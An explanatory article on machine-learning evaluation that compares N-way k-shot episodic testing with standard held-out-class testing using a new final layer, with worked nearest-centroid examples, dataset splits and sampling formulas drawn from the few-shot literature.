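# N-way k-shot episodic evaluation and standard held-out-class testing: what each measures about generalisation to unseen classes

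## What does it mean to test a classifier on classes it has never seen?

N-way k-shot evaluation and standard held-out-class testing both measure how well a trained classifier handles classes that were absent from its training data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input (a photograph, a sentence, a recording of brain activity) to one class from a fixed list. Researchers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on new examples of the same classes. To test it on new classes, they must first add those classes to the list of possible answers. The two protocols differ in how they add the classes and how they score the results.

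### The feature extractor and the final layer

Most neural-network classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor turns an input $x$ into a vector of $d$ numbers, its features, which we can write $f(x)$. The final layer, also known as the head, turns those features into class scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, write a typical final layer as a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $c$ columns, where $c$ is the number of classes in the training data. Each column $w_j$ belongs to one class, and the score for that class is the product $s_j = w_j^\top f(x)$. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

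$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{c} \exp(s_i)}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_j$. Training adjusts the extractor and the matrix together so that the correct class tends to have the largest $p_j$.

An ordinary test set contains new examples of the classes used in training. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising when an image belongs to no known class, states this condition formally by requiring every test label to come from the training categories. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption. Under this assumption, if the training data contain only cats and dogs, no other classes exist.

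A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model can recognise cats and dogs in photographs it was not trained on. It is no direct evidence about horses. Imagine a feature extractor that boils every photograph down to a single number, positive for cats and negative for dogs. It could score 100% on the ordinary test. Horses and cows would land somewhere on the same line, quite possibly in the same spot, and then no final layer could pull them apart. A different extractor, also at 100%, might happen to preserve hooves, horns and body size, which would be very useful for horses and cows and which the ordinary test never called on. (High accuracy on old classes may well go along with high accuracy on new ones. But that is something to measure, and measuring it takes a test on new classes.)

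Showing a trained classifier pictures of horses, a class it has never seen, and counting its correct answers doesn't test generalisation, because the count is always zero. A final layer with $c$ columns has $c$ possible answers, and "horse" is not among them. The count is zero even with the best feature extractor, so it can't distinguish a good extractor from one with random weights. Softmax doesn't help, because it divides all the probability among the known classes, and one of them must come first. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified a picture of rocks as a baseball and a fish from outside its classes as a hammerhead shark.

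One option is to let the model answer "unknown". In open-set recognition, as *SmoothOperator* describes it, the model computes an extra score for whether the input belongs to any known class, and returns "unknown" when that score falls below a threshold. This is useful, but it only tests whether the model can detect that a class is new. If horses and cows are both unseen classes, the correct output for both is "unknown", so the test doesn't measure whether the model can tell them apart.

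### Base, validation and novel classes

Experimenters test whether features carry over to new classes by setting whole classes aside before training. The model trains on labelled examples of the *base classes*. The *novel classes*, which many papers call unseen or held-out classes, are used only for testing. The split must be class-disjoint, meaning that no class is in both sets. *Connecting Giants* (2025), a paper on learning from few examples with large image-and-text models, writes this requirement as $\mathcal{C}_{base} \cap \mathcal{C}_{novel} = \emptyset$.

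Experimenters usually set aside a further group, the *validation classes*, for choosing how long to train, what learning rate to use and which saved version of the model to keep. If they made those choices by checking accuracy on the novel classes, the novel classes would influence the model. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, object to this practice and want the tuning done on validation classes that are disjoint from the training classes. Spare photographs of the base classes would be a poor substitute, because they favour whichever model is best at the base classes. Chen and colleagues use their validation classes to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

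Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, a review of the field, list the splits that researchers commonly use. Four of them:

| Dataset | Classes | Base | Validation | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | handwritten characters, with each rotation counted as a new class | 4,112 | 688 | 1,692 |
| *mini*-ImageNet | general photographs, 600 per class | 64 | 16 | 20 |
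| Stanford Dogs | dog breeds | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| CUB-200-2011 | bird species | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A class the model has never seen can be similar to its training classes or very different from them. In Stanford Dogs, a novel class is one more breed for a model that has already trained on 70 breeds. Chen and colleagues also test a harder case, in which the base classes come from *mini*-ImageNet and the novel classes are 50 bird species from CUB. Both setups are class-disjoint, but the bird species differ much more from the training classes than a new dog breed does.

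It also matters whether the base classes remain available as answers. In what Li and colleagues call generalised few-shot classification, test inputs come from both base and novel classes, and the model has to choose among all of them. This is closer to real life, where old classes still occur alongside new ones. The two protocols compared here are narrower because both the test inputs and the possible answers are limited to novel classes.

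### What the tester supplies about a new class

A model needs some account of each new class before it can name it, and testers differ enormously in how much they provide.

The most generous tests provide a large labelled training set. Dumoulin and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* that tasks in transfer learning (the reuse of a model trained on one problem for another) typically have thousands of training examples or more. With that much data, each class's location in feature space can be estimated with little uncertainty, so the score depends mostly on whether the features separate the classes.

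The tester may instead supply only a few labelled examples, typically between one and five per class in the few-shot work that Li and colleagues review. The small sample adds a second source of error. Even if the features separate horses from cows, the model can still confuse them because its one labelled horse was lying down in long grass. A few-shot score therefore depends on the quality of the features, which examples were chosen, and how well the model learns from them.

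Then there is the case with no labelled examples at all, only a name, a written description or a list of attributes. This is zero-shot classification, "shot" being the number of labelled images per class. It sounds as if it should be impossible, given what the final layer looks like, but the trick is to do away with the fixed columns. Several of the methods that Xian and colleagues compare score an image $x$ against a class $y$ with the formula

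$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \phi(y)$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $\phi(y)$ is a vector that describes the class, for example by listing whether it has stripes, hooves or wings. Training on the base classes fits $W$, which links visual features to descriptions. To add a new class, the tester writes down its $\phi(y)$, and $W$ stays as it was. The term has loosened since: Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Modular Classification*, point out that recent "zero-shot" methods often do use images of the target classes from the web, so long as nobody has labelled them by hand.

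Finally, the tester can ask whether two inputs belong to the same class, without naming the class. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes an early version by Koch and colleagues from 2015, in which two copies of a network with identical weights process one image each and are trained to predict whether the images match. *One-Shot Identification with Different Neural Network Approaches* (2026) applies the idea to faces, merging the two photographs into a single input for one network. The final layer doesn't need replacing for new people, because the output is still "same" or "different". Such a network can also do ordinary classification if the tester gives it one labelled example of each new class and takes the best match as the answer.

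### Training, adapting and scoring

"Few-shot learning" can refer to a way of training a model, adapting it to new classes, or evaluating it. People often confuse these three meanings, which leads to a lot of misunderstanding about what the scores mean.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate training from adaptation in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*. A training algorithm takes the base-class data and produces a model $f_\theta$. An adaptation algorithm takes $f_\theta$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of labelled examples of new classes, and produces a classifier $g$ that chooses among those classes. Scoring $g$ means counting how many other examples of those classes it classifies correctly.

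A model can be trained in the ordinary way, as a single classifier with $c$ outputs that learns all the base classes at once, or episodically. In episodic training, the model works through many small practice tasks. Each task has a handful of base classes, with one set of labelled examples to adapt to and a second set to classify. Training updates the weights using the model's errors on the second set. Dumoulin and colleagues explain that the practice tasks imitate the test conditions, on the hypothesis that this will improve test performance.

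A trained model can be adapted to new classes in several ways. One can freeze the feature extractor and fit a new final layer, briefly retrain the whole network on the new examples, or skip fitting and use a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the feature vectors of each new class and assigns an input to the class with the closest average. None of these methods is tied to a particular style of training. Luo and colleagues paired 25 trained models, some trained episodically and some not, with up to eight adaptation methods and kept the form of the test the same.

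How a model is trained doesn't determine how it is scored. Chen and colleagues train their baseline in the ordinary way on all the base classes together, freeze its features, and then score it on episodes. Dumoulin and colleagues also do the reverse, scoring episodically trained models on the complete test sets of a transfer-learning benchmark. "5-way 1-shot accuracy" therefore describes how a model was scored, not how it was trained.

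### Two meanings of "standard testing"

There is no agreed name for the alternative to episodes, and the obvious candidates are ambiguous. In *Hierarchic-EEG2Text*, for example, Sharma, Katti and colleagues (2026) try to identify which word a person is looking at from electrical recordings of the brain. They use "non-episodic evaluation" to mean a test on the same classes as in training, with the last layer unchanged, which is the ordinary test described above. This test covers 1,126 words from the training data, whereas their episodes present at most ten words at a time, from a pool of 392 new words, recorded from people who were also absent from training. The two scores could therefore differ because of the number of possible answers, the new words or the new people, as well as the use of episodes.

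Other papers contrast episodic evaluation with a test that also moves to a new set of labels. *Prompt-Based Metric Learning for Few-Shot NER* (2022), on finding names of people, places and other entities in text, contrasts episodes with "low-resource evaluation", which takes K examples of every label in the target dataset, classifies all the rest of its test set, and averages the results over several draws of the examples. *Constrained Few-Shot Learning* (2022), also on text, describes scoring each small set of labelled examples against all the test documents as a "more traditional approach". *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) distinguishes N-way k-shot testing from the "linear probe", which trains a new linear final layer on a frozen feature extractor, and describes the probe's few-shot form as typical classification with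 fewer examples.

From here on, *standard held-out-class test* means a test on all the novel classes together, with a new final layer. The term doesn't cover tests on unseen examples of the base classes, which are ordinary tests.

Episodic evaluation tests a model on many small tasks called episodes. For each episode, the tester draws N novel classes at random and gives the model k labelled examples of each (the support set), then measures its accuracy on other examples of the same N classes (the query set). The final score is the average accuracy over all episodes, often 600 or more.

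The standard held-out-class test is a single large task. The tester fits one new final layer for all the novel classes, normally with the feature extractor frozen, and scores it once on the entire test set for those classes. On *mini*-ImageNet, the classifier has 20 possible answers, compared with five in the usual episode.

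## How is an N-way k-shot episode built and scored?

An N-way k-shot test repeats one small experiment several hundred times. The tester fixes four numbers in advance: the classes per episode (N), the labelled examples per class (k), the query examples per class (q) and the number of episodes (E). On *mini*-ImageNet a typical run has N = 5, k = 1 or 5, q = 15 and E = 600. Those are the settings in *Learning to Compare* (2017), which introduced a few-shot model called the Relation Network. Each episode then goes like this:

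1. Draw N classes at random from the novel classes.
2. Draw k examples of each class. These form the support set.
3. Draw q further examples of each class. These form the query set.
4. Relabel the classes 1 to N.
5. Build a classifier from the support set.
6. Classify the queries and record the fraction that come out right.
7. Discard the classifier and go back to step 1.

After E rounds, the tester averages the E fractions.

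The support and query sets must not overlap, a condition that *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (Bennequin, Tami and colleagues, 2022) includes in its definition of a task. If an image appeared in both sets, a classifier could label it correctly by recognising the identical image. The same image can still appear in a later episode.

The class numbers assigned by the relabelling in step 4 apply only within one episode, so "lion" may be class 3 in one episode and class 1 in the next. *RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on reusing one few-shot procedure across many networks, shuffles the numbers at random for each episode. Without the shuffle, a model that trains on episodes might learn to associate "class 3" with a particular kind of input.

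Step 5 allows any adaptation method, from a nearest-centroid rule to retraining the whole network, so discarding the classifier includes undoing any changes to the weights. When Liu and colleagues compare their method with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a network, they reset those matrices for every episode. Otherwise later episodes would benefit from labelled examples in earlier ones, and the test would no longer be k-shot.

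### The score

Write $g_e$ for the classifier that the method builds in episode $e$, and $(x_j, y_j)$ for the query examples and their true labels. There are $Nq$ queries, so the accuracy for the episode is

$$a_e = \frac{1}{Nq} \sum_{j=1}^{Nq} \mathbb{1}[g_e(x_j) = y_j]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The reported score is the mean over episodes:

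$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} a_e$$

A classifier that guesses at random scores $1/N$ on average, so chance accuracy is 20% for a 5-way test and 5% for a 20-way test. A classifier that always gives the same answer also scores exactly $1/N$, because each class contributes the same number of queries.

Each $a_e$ is the accuracy of a classifier that is discarded by the end of the run. The mean estimates a quantity that *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) defines as a method's expected accuracy on a task drawn from some distribution of tasks, given a fixed number of labelled examples. Drawing tasks differently changes the quantity being estimated, even if the model and the images stay the same.

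(The letters vary between papers, which is a nuisance. Li and colleagues write "C-way K-shot", and in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* N stands for the number of examples per class.)

### A 3-way 2-shot episode by hand

The nearest-centroid rule is simple enough to work through on paper. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, call the centroid of a class its prototype and write it as

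$$c_n = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = n} f(x_i)$$

They measure closeness by the squared distance $\lVert f(x) - c_n \rVert^2$.

Suppose that the feature extractor turns each image into just two numbers, so that we can plot images as points. (A real one produces many more. The network that Snell and colleagues use produces 1,600 for a *mini*-ImageNet picture.) The support set has two examples of each of three classes:

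| Class | Support examples | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0), (2,0) | (1,0) |
| B | (4,0), (4,2) | (4,1) |
| C | (0,4), (2,4) | (1,4) |

Take a query at (2,1). Its squared distance to A's centroid is $(2-1)^2 + (1-0)^2 = 2$. The distances to B and C are 4 and 10, so the query goes to A. With two queries per class, the whole episode comes out as follows:

| Query | True class | Squared distance to A | To B | To C | Prediction |
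|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | A | 2 | 4 | 10 | A |
| (3,1) | A | 5 | 1 | 13 | B (wrong) |
| (5,1) | B | 17 | 1 | 25 | B |
| (3,2) | B | 8 | 2 | 8 | B |
| (0,3) | C | 10 | 20 | 2 | C |
| (2,3) | C | 10 | 8 | 2 | C |

Five of the six predictions are right, so the episode accuracy is 83%, against a chance level of 33%.

If two of A's examples are swapped, so that (3,1) is in the support set and (0,0) is a query, A's centroid moves to (2.5, 0.5) and all six predictions are right. The images and feature extractor are the same, but the score rises from 83% to 100% because of which images happened to be in the support set. Researchers therefore don't report the result of a single episode.

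The nearest-centroid rule is also equivalent to a linear final layer. Snell and colleagues show this by expanding the negative squared distance and dropping the term that is the same for every class, which leaves a score of $2c_n^\top f(x) - \lVert c_n \rVert^2$. The layer's weights for each class are $2c_n$, and its bias is $-\lVert c_n \rVert^2$. For the query at (2,1), the scores for A, B and C are 3, 1 and −5, which rank the classes from nearest to farthest. Each episode therefore gets a new final layer with one output per class, computed by averaging a handful of vectors, without training.

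### Where the protocol came from

The test in this form comes from Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They wanted a network that could take in a new class from one or a few examples without any change to its weights. Their model predicts the label of a query $\hat{x}$ as a weighted sum of the support labels:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{Nk} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i$$

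Here each $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere, and the weights $a(\hat{x}, x_i)$ add up to one. Support examples with features more similar to the query's get more weight. In the basic version, the weights are a softmax over cosine similarities (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction). $\hat{y}$ is a list of class probabilities.

We can apply the formula to the query misclassified above, (3,1), using a softmax over negative squared distances instead of cosine similarity. Snell and colleagues point out that either kind of model can use any distance. Three support examples, one from A and two from B, lie at a squared distance of 2 from the query. The others are so far away that their weights are close to zero. The three nearby examples have equal weights, so B gets a probability of about 67%. Applying the same softmax to the centroid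 distances gives B 98%. Both classifiers wrongly choose B, and episode accuracy counts the two mistakes equally despite the difference in confidence. With one example per class, the two methods give the same result because each centroid is that class's only example.

Vinyals and colleagues trained their network on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Episodic training began with this principle, which is why the training method and the test appeared together.

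Later results only partly support the principle that training should match the test. Snell and colleagues found it best to keep k the same in both, but training with more classes than the test would use worked better. For 5-way 1-shot tests on *mini*-ImageNet, they trained on 30-way episodes. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the ordinary way on all base classes, then gave them the classification rules of episodic models. Episodic training usually did slightly better than this when the training data came from ImageNet alone. With training data from several datasets, the advantage often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes did worse. The episodic test can also be used without episodic training, and Vinyals and colleagues used it to score an ordinary classifier as a baseline.

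The same paper also applies the protocol to text, using sentences with a missing word. The support set has sentences with gaps and the words that fill them, and the model must choose which of five words fits the gap in a query sentence. It didn't see any of the five words in training. Chance is 20%, and Matching Networks scored 32.4% with one example per word and 38.2% with three.

### The Omniglot and *mini*-ImageNet splits

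Vinyals and colleagues also settled which classes to hold out, in two datasets that few-shot researchers went on to use for years.

Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Its creators divided it by alphabet, and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) lists 30 alphabets with 964 characters for training and 20 alphabets with 659 characters for evaluation. The original one-shot test is a fixed set of 20 runs, each with 20 characters from a single alphabet (*AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, 2019). The model is given a drawing of one character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by a different person. It does this for all 20 characters in each run, making 400 classifications in total.

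Vinyals and colleagues instead divided the dataset by character, with 1,200 for training and the remaining 423 for testing, and drew the characters in an episode without regard to alphabet. They also added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Snell and colleagues followed this procedure and counted each rotation as a separate class, which gives 4,800 classes for training and 1,692 for testing. (The 4,112 base classes that many researchers now use are what remains of the 4,800 after they set 688 aside for validation.)

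These changes make the test easier in two ways. Under a split by character, a model can train on some letters of an alphabet and be tested on others. An episode that mixes alphabets also contains characters that look less alike. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who created Omniglot, acknowledged real progress on one-shot classification but complained that researchers had adopted splits and procedures that made the task easier. "20-way 1-shot accuracy on Omniglot" can therefore refer to two tests of quite different difficulty.

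*mini*-ImageNet has a similar problem because it exists in two versions. Vinyals and colleagues created the original because the full ImageNet was too cumbersome for quick experiments. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random, took 600 images of each, and shrank the images to 84 by 84 pixels. They used the first 80 classes for training and the last 20 for testing, with no separate validation classes. Most later work uses Ravi and Larochelle's 64/16/20 split, shown in the earlier table, which Snell and colleagues mention uses a different set of 100 classes. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even though both have the same name and 20 test classes.

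The 20 novel classes that Bennequin and colleagues list for *mini*-ImageNet include nematodes, king crabs, lions, three breeds of dog, school buses, electric guitars and trifle. Each 5-way episode uses five of these 20 classes, chosen at random.

### How much a run of 600 episodes covers

With 20 novel classes, there are

$$\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$$

different sets of five. A run of 600 episodes can include at most 600 of them, or just under 4%. That sounds like thin coverage, but the sets overlap heavily. Each class appears in 150 episodes on average, and each pair of classes appears together in about 32. If lions and golden retrievers are hard to tell apart, a run will almost certainly include that comparison many times.

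A run of 600 episodes with 75 queries each requires 45,000 predictions, but the 20 classes contain only 12,000 images. On average, an image is therefore used as a query almost four times, each time with a different support set and usually alongside different classes. The predictions are not independent, which matters for the confidence intervals that papers report with their scores.

Most of the variety among episodes comes from the choice of images. For any one set of five *mini*-ImageNet classes, each of the five labelled examples in a 1-shot episode can be any of 600 images, which gives about 78 trillion possible support sets. *tiered*ImageNet, a larger dataset, has 160 novel classes, which form about 820 million sets of five. Counting the choice of images as well, Bennequin and colleagues put the number of possible 5-way tasks there at about $10^{173}$. Nobody can run them all, so every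 episodic score is an estimate from a sample.

### Episodes of varying size

Fixing N and k keeps the test simple, but the score then measures performance on only one task size. Triantafillou and colleagues designed Meta-Dataset to vary both numbers from episode to episode. The benchmark contains ten image datasets, ranging from birds and fungi to sketches and traffic signs.

For most of the datasets, the sampler draws N uniformly between 5 and 50 (or the number of test classes, if there are fewer than 50) and then draws N classes. For Omniglot, it picks an alphabet and uses all its characters, as in the original test. For ImageNet, it picks a category from a tree of concepts and uses up to 50 of the classes under it, so an episode may contain only closely related objects.

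The sampler then decides how many images to use. Let $n_c$ be the number of images that the dataset has for class $c$, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of classes in the episode. The number of queries per class is

$$q = \min\left\{10,\ \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \lfloor 0.5\, n_c \rfloor\right\}$$

which keeps the query set balanced and leaves at least half of each class for the support set. The total size of the support set is

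$$|\mathcal{S}| = \min\left\{500,\ \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left\lceil \beta \min\{100,\ n_c - q\} \right\rceil\right\}$$

where $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small $\beta$ produces an episode with few examples even if the dataset has plenty. Finally, the sampler divides the support set among the classes, roughly in proportion to their size in the dataset:

$$R_c = \frac{e^{\alpha_c} n_c}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\alpha_{c'}} n_{c'}}, \qquad k_c = \min\left\{\lfloor R_c(|\mathcal{S}| - |\mathcal{C}|) \rfloor + 1,\ n_c - q\right\}$$

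The factor $e^{\alpha_c}$ is random noise between 0.5 and 2, and the "+1" guarantees every class at least one example.

Suppose an episode has five classes with 30, 60, 60, 100 and 250 images. Then q is 10. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the support set has a target size of 62. Without the noise, the five classes get 4, 7, 7, 12 and 29 labelled examples, which is three short of the target because of rounding down. The episode has no single k, and a method that favours classes with more examples will score lower on the balanced query set.

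Triantafillou and colleagues average accuracy over 600 such episodes for each dataset. Since every episode counts equally, a 5-way episode with 50 queries affects the mean as much as a 50-way episode with 500, although chance accuracy is 20% in the first and 2% in the second. The mean can hide such differences, and Triantafillou and colleagues recommend also plotting accuracy against the number of classes and the number of examples.

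*FLEX* (2021) applies the same idea to text on a smaller scale. To test transfer to new classes, its sampler draws 5 to 10 classes per episode. Half of the episodes have 1 to 5 labelled examples per class, with the number drawn separately for each class, and the other half have none.

### Fixed episodes and visible queries

If two research groups each draw their own 600 episodes, part of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Fixing the episodes in advance removes that part, because every method is tested on the same classes, support examples and queries. Omniglot's original 20 runs worked this way. Bennequin and colleagues later built a reproducible set of 5,000 tasks from *tiered*ImageNet and made their code and data public.

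Liu and colleagues use a much larger benchmark of 1,218 tasks, each of which pairs a dataset of text, images or audio with a frozen feature extractor. For each task they drew one set of 1,000 episodes, all 5-way 5-shot with 10 queries per class, and ran every method on that set with the same class numbering. Where a dataset has its own training and test portions, they took the support examples from the training portion and the queries from the test portion.

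They also distinguish inductive from transductive tests. In an inductive test, the classifier is given the support set and one query at a time. In a transductive test, it is given all the unlabelled queries together and can use them to work out where the classes lie. In the 3-way episode above, for example, it could detect unlabelled points between A and B before classifying any of them. The transductive version of their model scores about two percentage points higher on average than the inductive one. Both scores are 5-way 5-shot accuracies, so a reader can't tell from that label alone which kind of test produced them.

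## How does standard held-out-class testing work, and what does replacing the final layer do?

In the standard held-out-class test, the tester removes the network's final layer, whose outputs stand for the base classes, and fits a new one on labelled training images of all the novel classes. The score is the new layer's accuracy on all the test images of those classes.

The held-out classes are "unseen" only in the sense that the feature extractor was not trained on them. The new final layer was trained on images of these classes, sometimes hundreds per class. Neither part of the network was trained on the test images.

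*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a large test of this kind called ImageNet-CoG. Its base classes are the 1,000 classes on which most published ImageNet networks train, so a tester can use such a network as it is. The novel classes come from the rest of the full ImageNet collection, in five groups of 1,000 that are progressively less related to the base classes. The tester runs every image through the network once and stores the features from just before the old final layer. Each class has 50 images for testing, and the rest, at least 732, are available for training. Each group therefore has 50,000 test images and about 1.1 million training images, and every test image has 1,000 possible answers.

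Sariyildiz and colleagues also fit a new final layer for the base classes, even though the network already had one, so that they can compare base and novel classes fairly. ResNet50, a widely used image network, scores 75.8% on the base classes and 67.9% on the most closely related group of novel classes. The number of classes and the fitting procedure are the same in both cases, and the amount of training data is roughly the same, so none of these can explain the eight-point drop.

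Fitting the layer is a small optimisation problem. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, use a common version, which chooses the weights $W$ and biases $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\lVert W \rVert^2}{2Cn}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of image $i$. The first term is small when those probabilities are high. The second penalises large weights, and the penalty gets weaker as $C$ increases.

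The choice of $C$ can noticeably change the results. Lehmann and colleagues compared 100 models on satellite and aerial images. Their benchmark tests transfer in general and isn't strictly class-disjoint, but the procedure is the same. In a smaller experiment with five of the models, leaving $C$ at 1, the default in a popular software library, lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average and 7.8 in the worst case. The best values for two of the models differed by a factor of about 400, so any fixed value would have favoured one of them. In the main comparison, they therefore tried 40 values for each model and dataset, chose one using validation images, and refitted the layer. This takes seconds because the features are already stored.

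A single score on the test split is an estimate. Lehmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their scores by resampling their test predictions. The typical 95% interval was ±0.7 points on a dataset with 5,400 test images and ±3.0 points on one with 993. These intervals don't include the variation that comes from the choice of training images.

### Other ways to fill in the new layer

Training is only one way to get the weights. The nearest-centroid rule computes them directly from the centroids, with weights $2c_n$ and bias $-\lVert c_n \rVert^2$ for class $n$, as Snell and colleagues showed. For the earlier 3-way 2-shot episode, the complete layer is:

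| Class | Centroid | Weights | Bias | Score for query (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0) | (2,0) | −1 | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 |
| B | (4,1) | (8,2) | −17 | 16 + 2 − 17 = 1 |
| C | (1,4) | (2,8) | −17 | 4 + 8 − 17 = −5 |

A trained linear layer has the same shape and number of weights, but training sets their values, so it can learn to ignore a feature. If the extractor produced the second feature on a scale ten times larger for every point, the query (2,1) would become (2,10). Its squared distance would then be 101 to A's centroid and only 4 to B's, and the nearest-centroid rule would wrongly switch from A to B. A trained layer could undo the stretch by dividing its second weight by ten, although the penalty on large weights may prevent it from doing so perfectly. To learn such a correction, however, it needs enough labelled examples to tell a useful feature from a distracting one.

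A cosine layer is another option. Chen and colleagues use one in a method that they call Baseline++, where the score for class $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{f(x)^\top w_j}{\lVert f(x) \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

Only the direction of each vector counts, so having a longer weight vector doesn't make a class more likely to be predicted. Since every score lies between −1 and 1, the classifier multiplies the scores by a learned factor before applying softmax. Without that factor, no class could get more than 65% probability in a 5-way task, or 28% in a 20-way task, however good the match.

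The tester can also skip the layer and use the k-nearest-neighbour method, which assigns each test image the most common class among the k training images with the most similar features. Lehmann and colleagues ran both this method, with five neighbours, and a linear probe on the same frozen features. The linear probe scored 15.3 points higher on average. The two methods also ranked the models differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which means that they disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in five. One model, SwinV2-L, had an average rank of 33 with nearest neighbours and 16 with a linear probe.

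A held-out-class score therefore depends on both the feature extractor and the final layer used to classify its features. Model X's features may be better than model Y's with one kind of final layer but not with another, although seven of the ten best models were the same under both.

### An episode replaces the final layer too

The final layer changes in both the standard test and episodic evaluation, so replacing it doesn't distinguish the two. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* that the layer has to change in every episode because the network's outputs stand for different classes each time.

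Episodic evaluation is sometimes almost identical to the standard test. For their ordinary baseline, Chen and colleagues freeze the extractor and train a new linear layer on each episode's support set for 100 steps. They repeat this for 600 episodes, which amounts to fitting 600 linear probes, each on very little data. This baseline held up well against methods designed for few-shot learning.

The protocols differ in how many classes compete, how many labelled examples the layer gets, and whether the task is fixed or drawn at random. On *mini*-ImageNet the gap in size is large. Take an extractor that produces 512 features, and suppose that the tester splits the 600 images of each novel class into 500 for training and 100 for testing:

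| | Standard test | One 5-way 5-shot episode |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 5 |
| Weights in the new layer | 512 × 20 = 10,240 | 512 × 5 = 2,560 |
| Labelled images for fitting | 10,000 | 25 |
| Images to classify | 2,000 | 75 |
| Layers fitted for one reported score | 1 | 600 or so |

The standard test has about one labelled image per weight, while the episode has one per hundred. With 25 images in a space of 512 dimensions, a linear layer can almost always fit the support set perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random. Perfect accuracy on the support set is therefore no evidence that the layer will classify new images correctly. A huge number of different layers achieve it, and the query score depends on which one the fitting method produces. Simple rules such as the nearest centroid do well in episodes despite their rigidity because they allow only one classifier for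 a given support set. With 500 images per class, the data determine the layer much more tightly, and a trained layer can exploit differences between features that 25 images would not reveal.

### A few examples of every class

A hybrid of the two protocols uses the standard test's class list and test set, but only a few labels per class, as in an episode. The tester draws k labelled examples of every class, fits one layer for all the classes, and scores it on the full test set. The tester repeats this with a few different sets of examples and averages the results to reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky draw.

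This is the usual few-shot protocol for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, apply it to CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, on nine collections of aerial and satellite photographs. They draw 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images of each class and average three draws. On RESISC45, which has 45 kinds of scene, a linear probe on CLIP's frozen features scores 41.5% with one image per class and 77.8% with sixteen. The one-image result would be poor for a 5-way episode, where guessing gives 20%. Here guessing gives about 2%. (Some methods for these models also build a final layer from the names of the classes.)

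The "low-resource evaluation" used for finding names in text has the same design. In *Prompt-Based Metric Learning for Few-Shot NER*, the new method's scores with one example per label had a standard deviation of between 2 and 11 points across draws of examples, depending on the dataset, even though the labels and nearly all of the test text stayed the same. A fixed task removes the variation caused by which classes appear together, but scores still depend on which examples represent those classes.

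Sariyildiz and colleagues ran the hybrid and the full-data test on the same extractors, which makes it possible to see what extra labels do. The table compares two versions of ResNet50, one trained with labels and one trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The scores are for the closest group of 1,000 novel classes:

| Labelled images per class | Trained with labels | Trained with DINO |
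|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| 64 | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| All (at least 732) | 67.9% | 71.1% |

The ordinary network leads DINO by six points with one label per class but trails it by three with all the labels. The extractors, classes and test images didn't change, so the reversal must come from how much the final layer could learn. DINO's features apparently contain more information about the novel classes, but in a form that takes more examples to use.

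### Frozen or fine-tuned

When the extractor is frozen, labels from the novel classes can change only the final layer. If two extractors get the same kind of layer, the same labels and equally careful tuning, the difference between their scores comes from their features. The test then measures the information already in the features that a linear layer can use.

Even so, training may not account for all of the raw score. Lehmann and colleagues also tested an extractor with random, untrained filters and a baseline that uses only simple statistics of each colour channel, with no network. These averaged 53.4 and 43.0 over six datasets, compared with 76.8 for the best model. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the colour statistics alone reached 67.4%. Fields, forests and lakes have different colours, and a linear layer can learn to use those differences without a trained extractor. A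 linear-probe score is therefore easier to interpret when it is reported with a baseline of this kind.

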